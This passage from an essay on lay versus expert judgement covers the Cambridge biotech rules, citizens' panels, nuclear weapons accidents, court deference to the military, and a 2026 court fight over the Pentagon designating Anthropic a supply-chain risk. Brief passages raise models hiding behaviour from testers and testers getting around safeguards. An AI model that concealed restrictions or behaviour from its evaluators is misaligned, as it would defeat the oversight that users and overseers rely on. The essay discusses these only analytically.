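Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry in the long run because companies and their lenders valued predictability. Biogen's managers noted that Cambridge had already had its dispute over the research, while neighbouring towns might still have one. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected and the city considered a ban. But Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules cannot be the only reason it came to Cambridge.

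Sullivan had kept scientists off the board because of their self-interest, but the city had interests too. By 1982 it badly needed jobs and tax revenue, and no residents came to the hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci telling him before a vote that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in Cambridge. An AI company that promises a town a data centre could expect similar goodwill whether or not its models were safe.

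Massachusetts law gave local health officials the authority to decide. In the 1980s the state's highest court upheld a local ban on storing certain toxic chemicals and ruled that health authorities did not have to give reasons for their regulations. This settles who had the legal right to decide, but Lafont would hardly be satisfied with a decision that came without reasons, whether from a city or from scientists.

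### Ways to organise lay judgement

Moore thinks philosophers have focused too much on how a layperson can identify the real experts. Someone who cannot do an expert's work may still learn enough about the subject to question it, as the Cambridge board did. He describes three ways for a democracy to organise this questioning.

Under representative expertise, elected politicians question experts on the public's behalf, and ordinary citizens only need to make their problems known. But politicians are usually laypeople themselves, and Moore draws on Max Weber's advice that parliaments should have strong, independent sources of knowledge. A legislator who has to ask a developer what its system card means cannot easily challenge it.

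Participatory expertise brings citizens and experts together directly, often in a minipublic. This is a small group of randomly chosen people who learn about and discuss an issue. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, for example, such a group examines competing claims and writes a balanced summary for other voters. Moore traces the idea to Robert Dahl, who feared that elected governments were handing too much power to experts.

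Associative expertise is the knowledge that campaign groups acquire for their own purposes. AIDS activists in the United States learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. They also had leverage, because they could threaten to withhold their cooperation. Such groups do not aim to be impartial, but they are better than a minipublic at challenging what experts count as knowledge. Workers who refused to use an AI system until its developer answered their questions would have similar leverage.

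All three were present in Cambridge, where the council represented the voters, the board heard the experts, and Science for the People campaigned. Moore warns that they can also undermine one another. Constant challenges from campaigners may hide a real consensus, and some people manufacture doubt. But outsiders have little reason to trust a consensus that nobody can challenge.

Lafont objects to letting minipublics make decisions for everyone else. Their members often change their minds as they learn, so they may reach a verdict that most citizens, who did not hear the evidence, would reject. A Cambridge resident who had missed the 75 hours of testimony had to rely on the board's account of it. The elected council's vote partly meets this objection, since residents could vote the councillors out.

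Zeynep Pamuk's *Politics and Expertise* (2021) proposes a science court, in which experts who disagree argue their cases and question each other before a jury of citizens. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had suggested one in the 1960s, but with scientists as judges who would rule only on disputed facts. Pamuk wants citizens to decide, and hopes the debate will expose uncertainties and assumptions that an advisory committee might leave out of its report.

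The University of Minnesota has run a modest version as a course since 2018, with students arguing opposing sides of an issue before a jury of local volunteers. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* quotes a juror from a 2019 trial on nuclear power who trusted the information because he considered the students impartial. In Pamuk's court the experts would have positions to defend, so jurors would have less reason to trust them. Such a court could still help when evaluators disagree, as OpenAI and Sequitur Research did over biology, because each evaluator would have to explain its methods to the other in front of jurors with no stake in either organization.

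### Citizens' panels on AI

Most citizens' panels on AI have had less time and broader questions than the Cambridge board. In November 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow events held alongside the first AI safety summit. This People's Panel on AI heard from and questioned specialists over several days, and recommended a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI. Experts briefed the participants, who then advised the government. Neither panel ruled on whether a particular model's safeguards worked, and neither could bind a developer.

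This division of labour is often deliberate. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026), organisers generally ask such groups normative or political questions and avoid technical ones as far as they can, though the two cannot be fully separated. The foundation says randomly selected groups have a record of good decisions even in highly technical fields, citing the public dialogues of Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body. It does not explain how it judged those decisions to be good. So far, the panels show that citizens can discuss AI policy after a few days of briefing, but not that they can tell whether a safety measure is adequate.

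### Trust in companies and governments

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October, and published the results in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups had similar doubts about US companies and the government. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the experts. Similarly, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

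A citizen who deferred to the majority of these experts would therefore be sceptical of both the companies and the government. However, Pew chose its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they do not represent everyone who works on AI, and most of them may not have been experts on safety. The survey is also two years old and predates all the models discussed here.

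Surveys of trust also reveal little about how well people judge safety measures. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper. The word can refer to a system's reliability or to confidence in the institution behind it, so a patient who trusts an AI diagnosis may simply trust the hospital. The review also found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used. People tend to support systems that help a doctor and to be warier of surveillance, which suggests that they are responding to purposes as well as risks.

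### Time, framing and secrecy

Lay judgement takes a long time. The Cambridge board spent about 100 hours on testimony and deliberation while the research waited, and a similar panel on an AI model might still be hearing witnesses when the developer released the next one. However, the Cambridge board recommended standing conditions, which a permanent committee then applied to each project, instead of reviewing individual experiments itself. An AI panel could do the same, such as by deciding what evidence a developer must produce before any general release. It would have to revisit its conditions more often, because AI models change so quickly.

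Whoever organises a panel can also influence its verdict by choosing the question, the members and the witnesses. Sullivan selected the Cambridge board himself and confined it to public health, so its report treated the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as outside its charge. But the board could seek its own evidence and hire its own consultants, which made it harder to steer. The same problem arose in 2023, when Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which more than 1,500 people from four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Even if the discussion was fair, Meta had helped to choose the topic and had a stake in the answers.

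Random selection and letting opposing sides call witnesses each remove one way of influencing the result, but the sides can still differ in skill and resources. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had a more polished argument as well as better evidence.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Cambridge board could ask for building plans, but a developer that published exactly how testers had got around its safeguards would help attackers. A panel could hear such evidence in confidence. Its members could then judge the safeguards but could not fully explain their verdict to anyone else. Other citizens would have to defer to the panel, so Lafont's objection would apply to it almost as strongly as to a committee of engineers.

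Moore adds that openness can make expert judgement worse. Experts who know that the public is watching may do what looks appropriate to outsiders even when something else would work better. They also know things they cannot fully put into words, like a mechanic's feel for an engine. An evaluator who suspects from experience that a model is hiding something might leave this out of a public report because she could not defend it under questioning. A panel would learn more if it let her voice the suspicion and asked how often such suspicions had been right.

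## Nuclear weapons and the exclusion of lay judgement from defence

Secrecy would make it harder for a citizens' panel to judge an AI model, but it has almost entirely kept citizens from judging nuclear weapons. The argument from expertise is strongest in defence. Few people understand how a hydrogen bomb works, and a government can't explain the details to the public without also revealing them to its enemies. A president who learns of an incoming attack may have minutes to respond, and a mistake could kill millions of people. Courts often defer to military judgement for similar reasons.

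These reasons support different conclusions. The complexity of the weapons gives citizens a reason to believe the experts. Secrecy doesn't, because it stops citizens from checking what they are told and makes it easier for officials to mislead them. The need for speed is a reason to let one person decide whether to launch, but it doesn't apply to preventing accidental explosions, since engineers had years to decide how to do that. The harm an error could do makes expertise more valuable, but it also makes it more dangerous to trust the wrong people.

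### Dahl on guardianship

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) examined the idea that experts should make the decisions about nuclear weapons. He called rule by a minority chosen for superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship", and found versions of it in Plato, Confucius and Lenin. Dictators have often used the idea as an excuse, but Dahl did not think this refuted it, because democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their abuses. He thought the case for guardianship was probably stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other area of policy, because the decisions are so complex and could affect so many people.

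Guardians would need to know which ends are worth pursuing (moral understanding), know what a policy would do (instrumental knowledge), and have the will to pursue the public good instead of their own (virtue). A defender of guardianship would say that the scientists and officers who manage nuclear weapons have enough of all three qualities, or that a country could train people who do.

Dahl replied that strategic choices are never purely technical. They raise moral as well as military questions, such as whether to risk a nuclear war to prevent one, which targets to aim at and when to surrender. The American Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter on these questions in 1983, and Dahl observed that even its harshest critics accepted that nuclear decisions require moral judgement. He saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at moral judgement,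 and suspected that specialising might even dull their moral sense.

He asked his audience to compare two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost every American. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Suppose the chance of war is 1% under the first strategy and 4% under the second, in a country of 240 million people. These percentages are invented, but they make the expected number of deaths the same:

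0.01 × 240 million = 0.04 × 60 million = 2.4 million

Even if a strategist could supply every number, there would be no technical reason to prefer either strategy, because someone would still have to judge whether a small chance of losing the whole nation is worse than a larger chance of losing a quarter of it. In practice, the strategist could only guess at the probabilities, and Dahl thought this reduced the experts' advantage even further.

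Dahl also doubted that the experts' instrumental knowledge was as good as it looked. Specialists know one subject well and have to neglect others, and many of their judgements depend on assumptions about how the world tends to work. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both happened, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that the two sides go back to single warheads. He also mentioned that the American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply in 1982.

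These examples show that experts make serious mistakes, but not that citizens would have done better. Some critics of multiple warheads were scientists themselves. Citizens who had never heard of the warning centre could hardly have asked about its power supply.

In discussing virtue, Dahl distinguished delegating authority, which voters can later take back, from giving it up permanently, as guardianship requires. Authoritarian governments around the world had claimed to be the true guardians of the common good, but none had found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians or to remove those who failed.

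This is a strong argument against letting experts rule, but it leaves much of the case for deference intact. Dahl accepted that some judgements about weapons need specialised knowledge that most people cannot be expected to have.

Dahl's remedy was to give the public better means of judging. He hoped that new communications technology would give citizens specialist knowledge in a form they could use. He also proposed the forerunner of today's minipublics, which he called a minipopulus in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). It would consist of perhaps a thousand citizens, advised by specialists, who would deliberate for about a year. However, a minipopulus on nuclear strategy would need access to secrets that a thousand people would be unlikely to keep.

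### Limits in the weapons and limits in the strategy

How far a government has to exclude citizens depends partly on what it wants its weapons to do. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren (2025) distinguishes between limits on democratic control that come from the weapons and limits that come from assumptions about strategy.

The speed, destructiveness and reach of nuclear weapons inherently limit citizens' control over them. Citizens can withdraw their consent to a conventional war by refusing to enlist or to work in arms factories. But a few people can start a nuclear war, and it may be over before anyone else can object. It may also destroy the courts and parliaments that would have held those people to account. It would harm people all over the world, most of whom have no vote in any country that owns the weapons.

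Other limits are partly a matter of choice. In every nuclear-armed state that researchers have been able to study, the executive decides whether to launch, an arrangement van Buuren calls the nuclear monarchy. Only retaliation against an attack already under way has to happen in minutes. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, enough time to consult some legislators. India plans to retaliate after a delay, so in principle it could consult more people too.

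Voters may want their government to threaten a nuclear strike but never to carry one out. A candidate who admitted to agreeing would weaken the threat, so voters cannot tell which candidates are bluffing. Van Buuren thinks a government could avoid much of this problem by assuming that the mere existence of its weapons deters attack. It could then reveal far more about the weapons' costs, risks and history. American nuclear documents now take an average of 57 years to reach the public.

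She concludes that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic, but never democratic enough. Her argument about reach may apply too broadly, because carbon emissions and interest rates also affect foreigners who cannot vote on them. The distinction between the two kinds of limit is more useful. A missile's speed does not prevent a government from telling its citizens how its bombs behave in a plane crash, yet van Buuren notes that American officials denied accidents and distorted their history.

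### The bomb at Goldsboro

For most of the 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives until they were ready to arm it. Later sealed-pit weapons had the nuclear material built in. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects what officials wrote about them. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate first. In August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Eisenhower, who was also a layman on this subject, had already given the British prime minister an optimistic account of weapon safety without knowing about the new design.

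The engineers were less confident in private. A 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory that worked on the bombs' arming and safety systems, put the risk of spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. But its apparent author, the physicist Carl Carlson, also wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use. He listed a public reaction that might force cuts in military readiness among the dangers of an accident, so officials who agreed with him had a reason to keep the public calm.

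On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. One of them could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). According to a secret Sandia review quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), the aircraft twisted apart and pulled out a pin that the crew were supposed to remove from the cockpit. The bomb's generator switched on as the bomb fell from the plane. Pressure switches, a parachute, a timer and batteries then operated in turn, and the bomb sent its firing signal on impact. Only a switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers later said in an internal film that such switches had operated by accident some 30 times elsewhere.

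The Joint Chiefs' confidence in four mechanisms would have been reasonable if the mechanisms failed independently. In an invented example, if each failed in one crash out of 100, all four would fail together in one crash out of 100 million. But a fall from a plane operates several of them. If, in the same example, a crash set off three of them together one time in ten, and the fourth failed one time in 100, one crash out of 1,000 would cause a nuclear explosion. Treating the mechanisms as independent is the same mistake as counting a guru's followers as independent witnesses.

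*Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* recounts that newspapers reported the plane had been carrying nuclear weapons, but the Air Force maintained that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ralph Lapp disputed this in his book *Kill and Overkill* (1962), claiming that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, checked Lapp's account in a secret memo. According to Macdonald's *Inaccuracies* (2013), Jones corrected the figure to three out of four and complained that Lapp lacked objectivity. But he agreed with Lapp's central point that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Jones concluded that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role in the B-52", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost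 exploded in North Carolina*. The public first read the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

A reader in 1962 would have struggled to decide whether to believe Lapp or the Air Force. The Air Force had the evidence but also an interest in reassuring people, while Lapp was a qualified physicist who got several details wrong. Nobody without a security clearance could examine the bomb. The reader could reasonably have suspended judgement, although she might have noticed that "no danger" was a very strong claim, given that the plane had just dropped two hydrogen bombs.

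Even people who knew all the facts could describe them differently. Someone could say that the safety system had worked, because the switch had done what its designers intended. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues in January 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted an explosion. Someone who said the system had worked and McNamara would have disagreed about how many barriers are enough, which is a question about the acceptability threshold.

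### Dissent at Sandia

Two more bombers crashed and scattered radioactive material, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. According to the National Security Archive, a review afterwards set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of accidental detonation for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. By the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's experts had found that they could not predict when a weapon would detonate in some kinds of accident, or even calculate how unsafe it was. Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how one of them, Stan Spray, burned circuit boards and found that the charred material could conduct electricity along paths the designers had not intended.

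Senior officials decided that they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no bomb had yet exploded by accident. This was weak evidence. The Pentagon's own list records 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980. If none of 32 accidents causes a nuclear explosion, the highest chance per accident that is consistent with the record at 95% confidence is

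1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 9%

Several of those bombs did not contain their nuclear material, so the record is even weaker evidence than this. It would take about three million harmless accidents to support a limit of one in a million on the risk per accident.

Sandia's experts found the officials' attitude disturbing and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history published in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern. A citizen could not have taken Sandia's side, because she did not know there was a dispute. If she had tried to defer to the experts, she would have deferred to the Pentagon, while the people who knew most about the danger worked for a laboratory that could not speak publicly.

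In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster, a former head of a weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, to review the weapons. With access to classified evidence, they reported in December that the risk of unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had previously believed. They also criticised the Trident II missile because its warheads surrounded a rocket motor with a dangerous propellant and contained a more sensitive explosive than the safest type available. The Navy kept the warhead's design anyway. The panel showed that outsiders could judge the weapons if the government let them see the evidence, but its members had far more technical training than the average voter, and they did not decide how much risk to accept.

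### Missile-defence software

Much of the argument over missile defence did not depend on classified information. In 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, joined an official panel on the computing the system would need. He resigned from the panel, which paid its members $1,000 a day, in June 1985 and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of short essays.

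An engineer who tests a bridge with a light load and a heavy one can infer that it will carry the loads in between. Parnas pointed out that the same inference is unsound for software, because a program can work for one input and fail for another that is almost identical. Programmers usually make large programs trustworthy by correcting the faults that turn up in use. The missile-defence software would have to work the first time, against decoys and tactics that the enemy had kept secret, in a battle too short for anyone to correct it. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust such a program, even if someone could write it.

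The rest of the panel disagreed, reporting in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely coordinated parts that could each work independently. Three years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically in its first real battle. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out who was right.

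Programmers as well as the government had the relevant knowledge in this case, so even programmers without security clearance could assess most of Parnas's reasoning. Citizens could follow part of it too. They could understand without reading code that nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, and they could see that Parnas had given up a well-paid position to say so. But they could not have judged whether loosely coordinated parts would solve the problem.

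### How long a submarine lasts

British officials and their critics disagreed about a more ordinary engineering question, how long the country's nuclear missile submarines could stay in service. Britain keeps at least one of these submarines at sea at all times, which requires a fleet of at least three. In December 2006 the government announced that its four Vanguard-class submarines, designed to last 25 years, could serve for about 30. Acton (2008) explains in *The 'Trident Decision'* that, on this estimate, the second submarine would retire in about 2024 and a replacement would take 17 years to bring into service, so Parliament had to decide in 2007.

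Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and three other American specialists told a parliamentary committee that the submarines could probably run for 40 to 45 years. If so, Parliament could have waited until at least 2017. They noted that the United States had extended the life of its own missile submarines to 44 years. The British had already cut open HMS Vanguard's hull to replace the reactor core, and could perhaps replace its ageing steam generators the same way. Garwin's group also argued that a mistaken estimate of service life can become accepted as fact because senior officials don't know enough to question it. In the 1960s the US Air Force claimed that metal fatigue meant the B-52 had to be replaced, but outside questions prompted a review that overturned the claim.

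The defence secretary, Des Browne, replied that the Americans had designed and maintained their submarines for a longer life. He doubted that a longer extension was feasible, but objected mainly that it would probably be poor value for money. Acton suspected that the government also wanted to keep submarine builders employed, since the industry had lost many of its skills because of an 11-year gap between earlier designs. He thought this was a legitimate reason for the timing, but criticised ministers for not being open about it.

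Acton concluded that nobody without access to classified data could know which side was right, and Garwin admitted he was not certain himself. Even so, an outsider could notice that the government had not published a detailed cost comparison for a £15–20 billion decision. She could also ask whether Britain needed a submarine at sea at all times. Engineers have no special authority on that policy, which determined the timetable, but the committee discussed it much less than the steam generators. Acton thought people would have felt more entitled to an opinion if ministers had talked about jobs.

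Later governments kept the submarines much longer than 30 years. In 2010 ministers postponed the first replacement to 2028, and in 2015 to the early 2030s, when HMS Vanguard will be nearly 40. Garwin's group seems to have been right that a longer life was possible. It is less clear that the longer life was economical, because HMS Vanguard's last major refit took about seven years and included another new reactor core.

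Acton proposed that the government give security clearances to a few respected independent scientists, ask them to review its main technical findings, and publish a declassified version of their conclusions. The Drell panel had worked in much the same way. Citizens would still have to trust the reviewers, but would no longer rely only on the department that wanted the submarines.

### Remembered failures

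These cases are not a random sample, because journalists and historians look for near-disasters and have little reason to spend years requesting documents about a switch that worked. Suppose officials gave 200 assurances, of which 190 were sound, and historians wrote about eight of the ten false ones and two of the sound ones. Then 80% of the assurances readers had heard of would be false, compared with 5% of all the assurances given. The same bias favours dissenters, because people remember Lapp and forget the critics whose warnings proved unfounded.

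No nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the most important assurance has also held so far. Wellerstein considers current American weapons much safer than the Mark 39. The cases therefore do not show that experts working in secret are usually wrong, and civilian industries have given false assurances without military secrecy. But at Goldsboro and in the stockpile reviews, officials claimed more certainty than their own engineers could support. Outsiders with technical training sometimes noticed such problems, but most citizens had no way to.

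### How AI compares

AI developers also keep secrets, some of them for security. But anyone can try to make a chatbot misbehave, and Anthropic has paid outsiders to do it, whereas no member of the public could experiment with a Mark 39. To learn about training records and unreleased models, however, a citizen depends on the company almost as much as people in Goldsboro depended on the Air Force.

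Speed matters in both fields. A model that operates tools can do damage before anyone can discuss it, so engineers need the authority to shut it down at once. A model's release can be planned in advance, as officials planned routine bomber patrols with sealed-pit weapons. Developers hurry releases mainly because they have competitors, so in van Buuren's terms this limit on public control comes from strategy rather than the technology.

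AI developers are also private companies, which answer to their investors and largely decide for themselves what outsiders may examine. A British minister, by contrast, had to answer a parliamentary committee's questions about submarines, and Congress could send a panel to inspect government-owned warheads. However, AI developers need customers, and hospitals and schools can refuse to use an AI system they distrust, whereas the people of Goldsboro could not refuse the bombers that flew over them.

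Finally, engineers have much less operating experience with any particular AI model than they had with nuclear weapons. By 1961 they had worked on nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and could test each switch and battery, yet they still misjudged how the parts would behave together in a crash. AI companies replace their models within months and can hardly test them part by part. Because so many people use the models, common faults show up quickly, but rare and catastrophic ones may not. Parnas's objection applies to these rare faults, because nobody can responsibly cause a real catastrophe to test the safeguards.

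## Courts, military judgement and the dispute over Claude

A citizen who cannot tell whether Lapp or the Air Force is right about a bomb can suspend judgement, but a judge has to decide the case. Most judges know no more about weapons or software than other lay citizens, but they can order the government to produce evidence, and they usually have to explain in writing why they believed one side. In cases about the armed forces, American judges have mostly believed the government.

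### The American cases

In May 1970 Ohio National Guard soldiers shot dead four students at Kent State University during a protest over the Vietnam War. Other students asked the federal courts to supervise how the Guard trained and armed its members. The Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that it was hard to think of an area of government in which courts had less competence, and that the Constitution left such decisions to the elected branches. Courts could still hear complaints about specific unlawful acts, and a year later the Court let the families of three of the dead students pursue damages.

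Burger's point about competence is the argument from expertise, and it favours officers over anyone who knows less about training soldiers. But his point about voters favours elected politicians, even over officers who know more.

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. He lost the job after the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that decision. Justice Harry Blackmun described a clearance as a prediction about someone's behaviour, which takes experience, and said an outside body of non-experts could not decide how large a margin of error was acceptable. A security officer may well be better at predicting who will leak secrets,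 but how many good workers to turn away to prevent one leak is a question about the acceptability threshold. Blackmun left both the prediction and the threshold to the agency, although he allowed that Congress could provide for outside review.

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) concerned naval exercises off southern California, in which crews hunted submarines with sonar that can harm whales. A federal court had ordered crews to switch the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce its power in certain rare sea conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions because the lower courts had given too little weight to senior officers' predictions about the damage to training. The lower courts had reasoned that the Navy would lose little from the second restriction because the conditions were so rare. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that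 their rarity made it more important for crews to practise in them when they occurred, which an officer would probably have seen at once. But Roberts also wrote that military interests do not always outweigh others, so he gave the officers' word great weight without treating it as final, whereas Blackmun had come much closer to preemptive deference.

The law professor Robert Chesney examined this habit in *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), which covers the government's claims about facts rather than its reading of the law. The best reason for accepting such claims is that officials have secret intelligence and trained analysts, so they are more likely to be right. Chesney argued that judges should ask whether officials really have that advantage on the fact in dispute. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity required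 removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Researchers later found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the claim, and in 1984 a federal court overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction. Burger's other reason, accountability to voters, would not have helped the justices here, because winning an election does not make an official right about a fact.

### The Belmarsh decision

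Britain's highest court was less deferential in a 2004 case about detainees at Belmarsh prison in London. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament had allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. This departed from the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government had to show that an emergency threatened the life of the nation and that the situation strictly required the measure.

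Eight of the nine Law Lords who heard the case ruled against the government. Lord Bingham gave great weight to ministers' view that there was an emergency, because he considered it a largely political prediction, but he deferred much less to them on the response. The law left some British citizens free although they posed a similar threat, and it let foreign suspects go abroad, where they could have continued plotting. A judge could see this inconsistency without knowing how to assess intelligence. Lord Scott, who doubted that the emergency was as grave as ministers claimed, added that the public had not forgotten the faulty intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. In effect he was checking the government's track record, as Goldman recommends.

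The government's lawyer had argued that such decisions belonged to democratic institutions. Bingham answered that independent courts are themselves part of a democracy. The Law Lords could only declare the law incompatible with the convention, so their ruling did not free anyone, but Parliament replaced the law in 2005.

### How the dispute over Claude began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed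 the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he made a technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and a legal one, that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 he wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave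 and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the dispute escalated after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular operation. A Pentagon spokesman denied in February that the department had any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about how to use Claude than about who could set the limits. But the spokesman's denial, unlike a contract, would not bind the department later.

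On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

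Hegseth then made formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice of one designation on 4 March and the determination on 19 March. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, the two laws send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both California and Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They did not rule on the merits. Much as Roberts had weighed the whales against the Navy's training, they weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

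### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the department installed it. The government had since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

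Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond first. She also ruled that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, and that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked. But she did not believe officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security, the department had pursued a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and officials were still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model.

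Lin could reach this conclusion without deciding any difficult question about how Claude works. Like Bingham, she compared what officials claimed with what they did. The comparison is not conclusive, since a government can need a product and still distrust its supplier. But the memorandum's lateness is good evidence that the department had not used its expertise before it acted, and access to analysts is little reason to defer to an official who did not consult them.

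### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case concerns "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. As quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law's application depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

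Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions in Claude, while Lin had found that the company could not control the model once the department had it. Both can be right, because training takes place before delivery. The department's argument had shifted accordingly. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic's lawyers said the department now feared that the company would hide limits in a future model and that the department's tests might miss them. Hidden behaviour is hard to detect in testing, so this is a serious technical worry. But it applies to every supplier, and the department had to explain why it trusted the others more.

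The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less drastic measure would be enough. He had preferred to stop using Claude at once rather than slowly review each system that used it. The judges doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic much, since its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. They held that, given the need for speed, it was enough to let Anthropic respond after the decision. They also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish Anthropic for its advocacy, which the department had tolerated for years.

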